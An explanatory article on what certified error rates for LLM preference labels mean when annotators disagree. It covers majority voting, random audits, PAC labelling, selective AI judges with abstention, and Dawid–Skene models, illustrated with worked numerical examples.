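# What a certified error rate for preference labels means when people disagree about the right label

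## Preference labels, reference labels and error rates

A preference label is a record that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect hundreds of thousands of these labels to train models towards answers that people like and to compare finished models. At first people supplied nearly all of the labels. AI models now supply a growing share because their labels cost a fraction as much, and developers need a way to check how good these cheaper labels are. Statisticians have built methods that produce a certificate, which is a statement, valid under stated assumptions, that the error rate of a set of labels is at most some chosen level.

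*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) counts a label as an error whenever it differs from the one an expert would have given. This is close to the everyday meaning of "error" when the label describes what is in a photograph. The meaning is narrower for preference labels, because the "expert" is usually one hired annotator or the majority of a small panel, and careful people often pick different responses.

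### How annotators make the labels

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for collecting preference labels with OpenAI's InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. For each prompt, usually from an OpenAI customer, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses from a model. A ranking gives one preference label for every pair of responses, so four responses give six labels and nine give 36. To save money, OpenAI sent most comparisons to only one contractor each.

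Later collections put more work into each comparison. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, contains over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 people, with three to five annotators on each. The annotators rated each pair of responses on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to the reverse, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. Developers still pay people for this work partly because no program can check whether a story is engaging in the way it can check a sum.

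Many projects now use both people and models to label preferences. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators verify a "gold" set under a strict protocol, and language models then produce "silver" labels guided by the human preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, says that a human comparison costs $2–5, that a model comparison costs about a tenth as much, and that the model agrees with people 85–90% of the time. That figure measures agreement, though it is natural to read it as meaning that 10–15% of the model's labels are wrong. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba and found that the companies mostly explain what their annotators had to do and disclose much less about how the annotators were chosen and trained.

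### From labels to a trained model

Preference labels are mainly used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides RLHF into three parts: collecting preferences, training a reward model on them, and optimising the language model against the reward model under a constraint.

The reward model is a neural network, normally adapted from a language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual link between that number and the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

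P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.85 gives 70%, and a gap of 2.94 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the labels. The term for each label is small when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one and large when it scores much lower.

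Next the language model writes responses to a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point, which limits how much the training can exploit flaws in the reward model. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved. Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The reinforcement learning stage uses the reward model's score in place of new judgements from the annotators, so it matters a good deal what their earlier labels recorded.

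### Why several votes become one label

Two people who compare the same pair of responses often choose differently. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that Ouyang and colleagues hired as a check agreed 77.3% of the time. Projects that can afford it therefore buy several votes per comparison and combine them into one label. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset, gives the standard reason, which is that noisy labels can make it harder for a model to learn what earns a higher score. A single label is also practical, because the loss above needs a winner and a loser, and computing a labeller's accuracy requires a set of answers to compare against.

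Majority voting is standard in reward modelling, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Diverging Preferences*, and common across language processing, according to Xu and Jurgens (2026) in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of annotator disagreement. The details vary a lot. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the NVIDIA team averaged the three scores closest to one another. If those three lay more than two points apart, the team dropped the comparison, on the grounds that it was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something. For HelpSteer2, successive filters removed about half of all annotations, although the team acknowledged that some differences between annotators come from individual preference. The pipeline in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses three annotators and discards any pair with under 70% agreement, which leaves only unanimous pairs because two votes out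 of three is 67%.

Many open projects don't tally votes. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) examined the loss functions of several well-known projects. They found that developers reduce graded answers to "better", "worse" and sometimes "tie", then train on these labels, which has the effect of averaging them.

Most of these procedures make sense if disagreement is mainly noise, which is a large assumption. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of the comparisons in one dataset and 24% in another, and traced most of them to differences in taste or to vague prompts.

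### Mismatch, mistake and vote share

A reference label is the human label that other labels are checked against. It can be one person's choice, a panel's majority choice, or an expert's decision. The mismatch rate is the fraction of labels that differ from their reference labels. People report this fraction as an "error rate".

A mistake is a label that is wrong by some stated standard, which need not be the reference. Suppose a prompt asks for a drug dosage, and two of three annotators prefer a fluent response that gives the wrong number. A label that follows them matches the reference but is a mistake by the standard of medical accuracy. Xu and Jurgens argue more generally that majority voting can go wrong on complex tasks because experts may be outnumbered. A sound label can also differ from the reference, as when the reference is the choice of an annotator who was skimming.

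So a mismatch on its own is hard to interpret. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, give three possible explanations: the model is wrong, the human is wrong, or the text and the coding rule allow more than one defensible reading. They had 13 LLMs and three doctoral students classify the same texts from 14 political science studies. Apart from one older, weaker model, the LLMs agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and the disagreements clustered on the same texts. These annotators had a written codebook, which is more guidance than people generally have when choosing the "better" of two chatbot answers.

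The vote share of a response is the fraction of a stated population that would prefer it. If that fraction is above half, the response is the population majority. A project with three annotators per comparison can only estimate these from a small sample. The choice of population matters because different groups can prefer different responses. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged every pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Three AI judges each matched the crowd's majority more often than the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Each judge therefore has at least two mismatch rates, and the one a developer reports depends on which annotators the developer hired.

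### A worked example

Suppose we have 1,000 comparisons and call the more popular response in each one A. On 600 of them, 95% of people prefer A. On 250, 70% do, and on the remaining 150, 55% do. These invented numbers are plausible because two people picked at random would agree on 76.4% of the comparisons, which is between the two agreement rates from InstructGPT.

A labeller, human or machine, that always gives the population's majority label answers A every time, so its mismatch rate against that label is 0%.

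It mismatches the label of one randomly chosen person whenever that person prefers B. The expected number of mismatches is 600 × 0.05 + 250 × 0.30 + 150 × 0.45 = 30 + 75 + 67.5 = 172.5 out of 1,000, or 17.25%.

It mismatches the majority of three random people whenever at least two of them choose B. If B's vote share is q, this happens with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³, which is 0.725% for q = 0.05, 21.6% for q = 0.30 and 42.525% for q = 0.45.

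| Reference label | Mismatches on the 600 (95% prefer A) | On the 250 (70%) | On the 150 (55%) | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population majority | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Majority of three random people | 4.35 | 54 | 63.8 | 12.2% |
| One random person | 30 | 75 | 67.5 | 17.25% |

The labels are identical in every row. The 12.2% arises entirely because three people are a small sample, so their majority sometimes differs from the population's. Larger panels reduce this error only slowly when opinion is close. On a 55–45 comparison, a majority of even a 101-person panel would choose B about 16% of the time.

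The 17.25% is also the lowest expected mismatch rate any labeller can achieve against a single random person, because switching any label from A to B would raise the expected number of mismatches. This minimum can be much higher in real data. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, panels of five split three to two on 46.6% of pairs, and on average 74.1% of a panel sided with its own majority. A labeller that reproduced every panel majority would still mismatch a randomly chosen panel member about 26% of the time. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, is a real example of a three-person reference. It compares each verdict with the most common answer among three of its four annotators.

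Discarding split panels lowers the mismatch rate without improving any label. Three random people would be unanimous on about 646 of the 1,000 comparisons, and the labeller would mismatch on roughly 20 of those, a rate of 3.2% instead of 12.2%. The rate falls because the rule discards 63% of the 70–30 comparisons and 74% of the 55–45 ones.

### Random slips or two groups

Vote shares do not show why 30% of people chose B on those 250 comparisons. Two versions of the example fit the same vote shares equally well.

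In the random-slips version, everyone would prefer A on a careful reading, but on each comparison each person has a 30% chance of picking B through haste or misreading. In the two-groups version, the same 30% of people prefer B on all 250 comparisons, perhaps because they like short answers and A is always the long one, while the other 70% always prefer A. On the other 750 comparisons, dissent is spread evenly across people in both versions. Both versions produce the same vote shares and the same numbers in the table.

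The two cases differ in whose choices the labeller mismatches. With random slips, it mismatches each person's choices 17.25% of the time on average. With two groups, it never mismatches the larger group on the 250 split comparisons, so the total for a member of that group is 30 + 0 + 67.5 = 97.5, or 9.75%. For a member of the smaller group, the total is 30 + 250 + 67.5 = 347.5, or 34.75%. The average weighted by group size is still 17.25% (0.7 × 9.75 + 0.3 × 34.75), so it doesn't show the difference between the groups.

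The choice of panel also becomes riskier. Suppose the same three people supply the reference for the whole set. With random slips, the expected mismatch rate is about 12.2% whoever they are. With two groups, the expected rate for the same preference labels depends on who is on the panel. It is 6.8% if the panel contains at most one member of the smaller group (a 78.4% chance) and 31.8% if it contains two or three (a 21.6% chance).

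Real annotators show both patterns. Xu and Jurgens separate random from systematic variation, and cite evidence that annotators answer inconsistently about a quarter of the time and that individuals have stable leanings. Telling the two patterns apart requires tracking each annotator across comparisons. If the cause is random slips, someone who chose B on one of the 250 has a 30% chance of choosing B on another, but if there are two groups, the chance is 100%. Public data often do not allow this check. Of the four preference datasets Jha examined, one never gave the same item to two people, and another came only as aggregated scores without annotator identities.

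### From a low mismatch rate to "rarely mistaken"

A developer who holds a certificate will want to conclude something about the quality of the labels. The inference needs three premises:

1. The labels rarely differ from the reference labels.
2. The reference labels are what the annotators, as a body, prefer.
3. What the annotators prefer as a body is the correct label.

The conclusion is that the labels are rarely mistaken.

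Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find that RLHF relies on much the same assumptions: each person has a preference, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when people disagree. They consider this a fair approximation when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views, which is plausible when one response is clearly better. In other cases, reference labels can reflect preferences poorly. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts.

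*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling many people's comparisons produces a score that depends on the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function, and does not recover a neutral "human preference". Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT was aligned to a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

A certificate covers only how often the labels differ from the reference. If the reference in the worked example is the population majority's preference, that rate is zero in both versions. In the version with random slips, the labels on the 250 split comparisons are also what every person would choose on a careful reading, so they are correct for everyone. In the version with two groups, the labels still match the reference, but three people in ten prefer the other response on all 250 comparisons. Calling those labels correct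 depends entirely on the premise that the majority's preference determines the right label for everyone.

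## What a certificate of label error guarantees

### A random audit

The simplest way to certify a set of preference labels is to check a random sample of them. Suppose a developer draws 500 labels from a large set, obtains a reference label for each comparison and finds 20 mismatches. The mismatch rate in the sample is 4%. The rate in the whole set could be higher, since another 500 might have turned up more mismatches, so the developer adds a margin. The usual normal approximation gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

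0.04 + 1.645 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500) ≈ 0.054

The developer can then certify with 95% confidence that at most 5.4% of the labels differ from their reference labels. The 95% means that if the developer repeated the audit many times on fresh random samples, about 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true rate.

The normal approximation tends to give a slightly low upper bound when mismatches are rare. An exact binomial calculation gives 5.8% for the same audit, and Hoeffding's inequality, which is cruder but works for any quantity between 0 and 1, gives 9.5%. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) compares how many expert checks different methods needed on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. To estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence, the normal approximation needed 1,481 checks, even with the true variance supplied.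 Serfling's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's for sampling without replacement, needed 4,154. The paper's own method needed a median of 603, because it checked more records in the groups where the labels were least certain and then reweighted the results. Its bounds also stay valid after every check, so an auditor can stop as soon as they are tight enough. With an ordinary bound, stopping at the first favourable result makes the labels look better than they are.

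A mismatch rate gives every mismatch the same weight, even though some affect results more than others. In the Kenyan data, wrong labels inflated a measure of species diversity by 65%. Mistaking cattle for a lion can add a rare species to the count, while confusing two common, related species changes little. Similarly, the mismatch rate for a preference dataset counts a wrong label on medical advice the same as one on a limerick.

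Lin and colleagues treat the expert's label as the truth, while acknowledging that experts can err. Experts labeling wildlife may slip occasionally, but when the labels are preferences, disagreement between people can account for most of the measured error. In the worked example of 1,000 comparisons, an audit against single people's choices would give an error rate of at least 17.25% on average, however good the labels were.

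### PAC labelling

An audit measures labels that a developer already has. Probably approximately correct (PAC) labelling, the method of Candès and colleagues, mixes cheap AI labels with expert ones to build a set that meets a limit. The developer chooses a maximum mismatch rate ε and a probability of failure α, say 5% each. An AI model labels all n comparisons and gives each label an uncertainty score, which can be as simple as one minus the confidence it states when prompted. The method then has four steps:

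1. For any cut-off u, define L(u) as the number of comparisons with uncertainty of u or less on which the AI's label differs from the expert's, divided by n.
2. Buy expert labels for a random sample of the comparisons.
3. From the sample, compute an upper confidence bound on L(u) for every u, at level 1 − α.
4. Find the lowest u at which this bound exceeds ε. Keep the AI's labels below that cut-off and buy expert labels for everything at or above it.

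Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, so a 5% limit allows 500 mismatches. If the comparisons are sorted from least to most uncertain and the AI's 501st mismatch is on the 7,000th, the developer would ideally keep the first 6,999 AI labels and buy expert labels for the other 3,001. The developer can't see where that point is, and the bound is conservative, so the cut-off usually falls earlier. If the uncertainty scores are poor, the certificate is still valid, but mismatches turn up early in the ordering and the developer has to buy more expert labels.

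Step 3 may involve thousands of confidence bounds. Someone who computes thousands of 95% bounds should normally expect some to fail, and would have to widen them all to compensate. PAC labelling avoids this because L(u) can only rise as u rises. Let u* be the lowest cut-off at which the true L(u) exceeds ε. Any cut-off at or below u* is safe, so the finished set can break the limit only if the method picks one above u*. That can happen only if the bound at u* fails, coming out at ε or less when the true value is greater, which has probability at most α. Only this one bound has to hold, because u* does not depend on the sampling.

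The proof treats the comparisons and their expert labels as fixed, and the only randomness is in which comparisons the developer samples. It therefore does not assume that the comparisons resemble one another, but the certificate covers only this dataset, not future ones.

Candès and colleagues tested the method on three text-annotation tasks with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, setting both ε and α to 5%. They ran each task 1,000 times and reported the 95th percentile of the mismatch rate, which should be at most 5%.

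| Task | Mismatch rate of GPT-4o alone | Mismatch rate with PAC labelling (95th percentile) | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 4.1% | 13.8% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 4.6% | 28.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 3.8% | 18.1% |

A simpler rule kept every AI label with a stated uncertainty below 10%. Its mismatch rates were 3.0%, 10.1% and 7.1%, which exceeded the limit on two of the three tasks. The researchers also tried the normal approximation in step 3, which saved more expert labels but raised the 95th percentile to between 5.2% and 5.9%. Sending each article to whichever model seemed more reliable, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised the saving on political bias to about 42%.

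The rates in the table are low partly because many labels came from experts, and expert labels count as having no mismatches. On political bias, GPT-4o supplied only about 14% of the final labels, so a 5% error limit for the whole set would allow more than a third of GPT-4o's labels to be wrong.

When the "expert" is one ordinary annotator, this way of counting means that paying for human labels can improve the certificate while making the labels match the majority less often. In the worked example, suppose the AI always picks the more popular response and is most certain on the 600 comparisons where 95% of people agree. PAC labelling could keep those 600 labels and send the other 400 comparisons to randomly chosen annotators, whose choices are the reference. The expected mismatch rate is then 30 in 1,000, or 3%, which is within a 5% limit. But the annotators would choose the less popular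 response on about 142 of the 400, so the mismatch rate against the population majority would rise from 0% with the AI's labels alone to about 14%.

### Certificates for accepted comparisons only

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let the AI abstain. Their "judge" is a language model that picks the better of two responses and reports a confidence. It accepts a comparison, meaning that it returns a label, only if the confidence is at least some threshold λ. The goal is to choose λ so that

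P(judge's label = human label | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

The developer needs a calibration set, a sample of comparisons with human labels. The researchers used about 400 to 500 comparisons in their experiments. For a given threshold λ, the developer counts how many calibration comparisons the judge accepts and how many of the judge's labels on them differ from the human labels, then computes an exact binomial upper bound on the error rate. The true error rate exceeds this bound with probability at most δ, which the researchers set at 10%. If the judge accepts 300 comparisons and the error limit is 15%, the threshold passes with up to 36 mismatches, or 12%.

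The search for λ uses fixed sequence testing. The developer starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, lowers it step by step until the bound exceeds the limit, and keeps the last threshold that passed. Unlike L(u), the error rate among accepted comparisons can rise or fall as the threshold is lowered. The search still needs no correction for multiple tests, because the order is set in advance and the search stops at the first failure. It can end on a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the limit only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes, and the probability of that is at most δ.

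The certificate holds for any confidence measure, but a poor one forces the judge to abstain often. Judges are overconfident when they report the probability of their answer. In the researchers' alternative, "simulated annotators", they prompt the model five times, each time with examples of one real annotator's choices, and average the resulting probabilities. With GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.217 to 0.095. Most of the improvement may have little to do with imitating people, because the gap still fell to 0.113 when the researchers replaced the annotators' choices in the examples with coin flips.

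The full system saves money by starting with a small model and passing a comparison to a larger one only if the small model abstains. Each of the three models gets a third of the failure probability, so the chance that any of them exceeds the limit is still at most 10%.

The main chatbot test used ChatArena, a set of 5,200 comparisons from a website where visitors judge answers from competing models. GPT-4 matched the human label about 78% of the time when it had to label everything. With a target of 85% agreement, the full system labelled 63.2% of comparisons (its coverage) and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data, consistent with the allowed 10% failure probability. When GPT-4 was the judge, choosing the threshold from the observed error rate with no margin met the target in only 54% of splits.

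### High probability and on average

Jung and colleagues' certificate holds with high probability. If many developers each drew their own calibration set, at least 90% of them would have an error rate within the limit. Some other methods control only the average error rate across developers, so with a limit of 10%, half of them could have an error rate of 5% and the other half 15%. An average guarantee may be enough for a company that recalibrates every week, but a developer who calibrates once can't tell which half they are in.

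In *SCOPE*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) aim for an average guarantee on accepted comparisons. They show the judge each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities. The uncertainty score is highest when the average is 50%, which penalises a judge that favours whichever response comes first. They then pick the loosest threshold at which the number of calibration mismatches, plus one, is no more than the limit times the number accepted. With 300 accepted and a 15% limit, this allows 44 mismatches, compared with 36 under the high-probability rule. On Chatbot Arena, with a 10% limit, the model Llama-3.1-70B accepted 58.3% of comparisons with an average error rate of 9.9%, compared with 19.8% when it labelled everything.

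The proof of SCOPE's guarantee has a gap. It assumes that a new comparison is still interchangeable with the calibration comparisons after the threshold is set, but the rule chooses a threshold at which the judge makes few errors on the calibration comparisons, without using the new one. Suppose a judge is wrong 20% of the time and its uncertainty scores are pure noise. With a limit of 10%, the rule accepts some comparisons whenever the ten least uncertain calibration labels are all right, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Because the scores are noise, 20% of the labels it then accepts will be wrong on average, twice the limit. The average error rates in the researchers' experiments were all within the limit, so SCOPE seems to work well when the scores are informative, but it is better to treat it as a good rule of thumb than as a certificate.

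*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives a sounder average guarantee. Its method compares the uncertainty of each new label with those of the wrong labels in the calibration set. A new label that is more certain than nearly all of the wrong ones is probably right, and a standard multiple-testing procedure determines how many such labels to accept. The experiments used images, exam questions, mathematics and code, which have answer keys. For alignment tasks, the paper defines a correct output as one that aligns with human preferences, but doesn't specify whose.

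*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, August 2026) combines several judges and limits the share of all comparisons on which the system returns a wrong label. An abstention can't be wrong, so this share only falls as the threshold gets stricter, as the standard proof requires. However, this gives a weaker guarantee about the accepted labels. In one test on long-running social chats, three differently prompted copies of one model voted on each pair, with a limit of 10%. The system accepted 49.5% of pairs and was wrong on 9.7% of all pairs, so about one in five accepted labels was wrong.

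For panels of different models, the same team calibrates each judge separately, fixes the ratios between their thresholds, and then tightens or loosens all the thresholds together. This accepted more comparisons than giving every judge the same threshold. But the ratios come from the same calibration data as the final threshold, so the calibration comparisons again influence the thresholds in a way that a new comparison does not. A strict proof would need separate data for the ratios.

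The methods therefore put limits on different quantities and rely on different assumptions:

| Method | What the limit applies to | How the limit holds | Sampling assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Mismatches among all labels | With high probability | The developer checks a random sample |
| PAC labelling (Candès and colleagues) | Mismatches among all labels, with expert labels counted as correct | With high probability | The developer checks a random sample |
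| Trust or Escalate (Jung and colleagues) | Mismatches among accepted labels | With high probability | Calibration and new comparisons are independent draws from one distribution |
| SCOPE (Badshah and colleagues) | Mismatches among accepted labels | On average, but the proof has a gap | Calibration and new comparisons are exchangeable |
| Conformal Labeling (Huang and colleagues) | Mismatches among accepted labels | On average | Calibration and new comparisons are independent draws from one distribution |
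| Multi-expert control (Cheng and colleagues) | Accepted mismatches as a share of all comparisons | On average, with a gap in the proof for panels of different models | Calibration and new comparisons are exchangeable |

The calibration and new comparisons are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, which is a slightly weaker condition than independence. Both conditions fail if the data change after calibration. Jung and colleagues tested one such change by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The system still met an 85% target in 91.0% of splits, although coverage fell to 55.4%.

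That test changed the chatbots, but the assumption also covers the people who supply the labels. If three annotators label all 500 calibration comparisons, the developer has sampled 500 comparisons but only three people. The binomial bound does not account for the small number of people. In the two-groups version of the worked example, the expected mismatch rate was 6.8% with some three-person panels and 31.8% with others. A developer who happened to hire a panel with the lower rate could obtain a valid certificate at 10%, but it would apply only to that panel.

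### Whose choice is the reference

Every method above takes the reference label as given. Correcting for an unreliable reference requires a model of how annotators err, and conformal methods for ambiguous labels need several people's votes on each item.

Jung and colleagues say they want a judge to agree with the majority of human annotators, and they define the human label as the most common choice when a comparison has several annotations. They certify this agreement on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts with multiple annotations per comparison. ChatArena has only one annotation per comparison, so there the same theorem certifies agreement with the one visitor who voted, which is a different claim. In the worked example, identical labels have a mismatch rate of 12.2% against a majority of three random people and 17.25% against one. With enough calibration data and a limit of 15%,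 the labels would pass when compared with the majority but fail when compared with one person.

An 85% target is therefore harder to reach on ChatArena than it looks, and a judge's agreement with the majority could be well above the certified figure. The certificate can't show by how much, because ChatArena has no second vote to compare with.

To produce their reference, Cheng and colleagues instead had three members of the research team label each of 1,800 pairs of chatbot replies independently, then discuss any disagreements until they reached a consensus. Discussion can catch an oversight, such as a reply that contradicts something earlier in the conversation. It can also turn a real difference in taste into a unanimous label, and the certificate treats both outcomes the same way.

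### What coverage and ties leave out

A selective certificate places no limit on errors among the comparisons that the judge skips. On ChatArena, the system labelled 63.2% of comparisons with an error limit of 15%. If a developer needs labels for the whole set, and the judge's guesses on the rest could all be wrong, the limit for the whole set is

0.632 × 0.15 + 0.368 × 1 ≈ 0.46

The real error rate would be much lower, because GPT-4 was wrong on only about 22% of comparisons when it labelled all of them. But a developer can't derive a figure like that from the 85% certificate, and has to audit the skipped comparisons too in order to certify it.

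Annotators also disagreed more on the comparisons that the judge skipped. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new annotations on each of 600 ChatArena comparisons and measured what fraction of the annotators sided with their own majority. With the target at 90%, the average was 0.902 on accepted comparisons and 0.815 on skipped ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in how similar the responses were in length or wording, which suggests that the judge was responding to something closer to real ambiguity.

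An agreement level of 0.815 is lower than it sounds, because three people flipping coins would average 0.75 on this measure and five would average 0.69. If every panel had three members, 0.815 would mean that about 56% of the panels split two to one, and 0.902 would mean that about 29% did. So contested comparisons are more common among the abstentions, but many remain in the accepted set. In one example from the paper, a small model accepted a pair of summaries on which only 60% of annotators agreed.

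Ties are another omission. Badshah and colleagues removed every comparison that people had marked as a tie, and Cheng and colleagues let their annotators choose "tie" but computed their results without those pairs. Removing ties simplifies the mathematics by making the problem binary, but it also removes many of the comparisons on which a forced choice means least. A developer can't remove ties from new data without asking people which pairs they consider tied. If the new data contain ties and the calibration set doesn't, they come from different distributions and the guarantee no longer holds.

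One of the datasets Jung and colleagues used, Auto-J, does have a tie label. When GPT-4 judged every comparison in it, it matched the human label on only 63.2%, and the researchers suggest that the extra option may be the reason. To reach their target of 80% agreement, their system had to abstain on 57.4% of comparisons.

### The case for abstaining

A defender of these methods can reply that a judge ought to abstain on contested comparisons. If people split evenly between two responses, neither label is much better than the other, and a labeller shouldn't pretend otherwise. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) supports this view theoretically by describing an algorithm with "proper abstention", which abstains only where the true distribution of labels is close to 50/50. This also stops the algorithm from spending its labelling budget on questions that more labels can't settle. The agreement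 figures from ChatArena suggest that real judges do something similar, though less reliably.

The reply is a good defence of abstaining, but it also means that the certificate is mainly about the easier comparisons. It leaves open what happens to the harder ones. If the developer discards them, the final dataset contains less disagreement than the population does. If the developer sends each one to a single annotator, as PAC labelling would, that person's choice becomes the label and counts as correct.

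Proper abstention also does nothing about lopsided disagreement. In the worked example, an ideal judge would abstain on the 150 comparisons where opinion is split 55–45 and accept the other 850. Its expected mismatch rate with a randomly chosen person on the accepted comparisons is (30 + 75) / 850, or 12.4%, so with enough calibration data it could pass a 15% limit with 85% coverage. In the two-groups version, that average combines a rate of 30 / 850, or 3.5%, for a member of the larger group with (30 + 250) / 850, or 32.9%, for a member of the smaller one. The smaller group's rate is more than twice the certified limit, even though the judge abstained on every comparison where opinion was almost evenly split.

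## Models that assume one hidden correct label

The certificates above take the reference labels as given, even if a hurried annotator supplied them. A developer who has several votes on each comparison can try to infer the correct labels by estimating how reliable each annotator is. The statisticians Dawid and Skene introduced the standard method in 1979 to recover patients' true answers from inconsistent records. Their method is a latent truth model, which assumes that every item has one hidden correct label and treats each annotator's label as a noisy report of it.

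### The Dawid–Skene model

In *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) call the model a workhorse of crowdsourcing. The model assumes that each comparison i has a correct label that nobody observes, and π(t) is the share of comparisons whose correct label is t. Each annotator j has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry Cⱼ(t, k) is the probability that the annotator answers k when the correct label is t. The table can represent habits as well as carelessness. For example, an annotator who favours whichever response comes first will often answer "first" when the second response is better.

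The model also assumes conditional independence. Once the correct label is fixed, one annotator's answer gives no further information about another's. The probability of all the votes on a comparison is then

P(votes on i) = Σₜ π(t) × Πⱼ Cⱼ(t, j's vote on i)

The correct labels would be easy to estimate if we knew the confusion matrices, and the matrices would be easy to estimate if we knew the labels. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between the two:

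1. Expectation step: keep the matrices fixed and compute γᵢ(t), the probability that t is the correct label for comparison i. This is the term for t in the sum above, divided by the whole sum.
2. Maximisation step: keep those probabilities fixed and re-estimate the matrices. The new Cⱼ(t, k) is the fraction of j's answers that were k, with each comparison weighted by γᵢ(t). The new π(t) is the average of γᵢ(t).

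Suppose one annotator is 90% accurate and two others are 60% accurate, and both labels are equally common. The first votes for A and the other two vote for B. The expectation step calculates 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for B, so A is correct with probability 80%, although B won the vote. The maximisation step then counts this comparison as 0.8 of a right answer for the first annotator and 0.2 for each of the others.

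The algorithm can start from the majority vote, as Li and Yu (2014) note in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*. Each round then improves the fit, but the algorithm can stop at a local optimum instead of the best overall solution.

A full confusion matrix has two free numbers per annotator for a choice between two responses, and six if ties are allowed, which is a lot to estimate from 20 labelled comparisons. A simpler version gives each annotator a single accuracy a. If both labels are equally common, the most probable label is the one that wins a vote in which each annotator's vote is weighted by ln(a / (1 − a)), the log-odds of being right. An annotator with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20, one with 60% gets 0.41, and one who guesses gets zero.

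In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the full model to preference votes, with "tie" as a third label. They acknowledge that open-ended tasks rarely have a single correct response, and describe the latent preference as a statistical summary of conflicting votes. But the equations are the same whether the latent preference is treated as the correct label or as a summary, and an annotator whose votes differ from it still gets a lower reliability score.

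### When the votes reveal who is accurate

It may seem odd that anyone can measure accuracy without an answer key. Suppose three annotators have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% and err independently. The first two agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons. The first and third agree on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. These three agreement rates are all a developer needs. If x = 2a − 1, two annotators agree with probability (1 + x₁x₂) / 2, so the three rates give the products 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then

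x₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

and x₁ is either 0.8, for an accuracy of 90%, or −0.8, for an accuracy of 10%. With only two annotators there would be one equation and two unknowns.

The negative solution is a real ambiguity because the votes would be the same if every correct label were reversed and the annotators had accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. Developers rule out the negative solution by assuming that annotators generally do better than chance.

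Earlier proofs that full confusion matrices can be recovered relied on how often each trio of annotators gave each combination of answers, which takes a lot of data to estimate. Ibrahim and colleagues show that pairs can be enough, up to a relabelling of the answers. Their main conditions are that annotators share enough comparisons and that, for each label, at least one annotator rarely gives it by mistake. No annotator has to label everything, but they suggest assigning work so that every pair overlaps. The method can't be used if each comparison goes to only one person, as in most of InstructGPT's data, because no pair overlaps.

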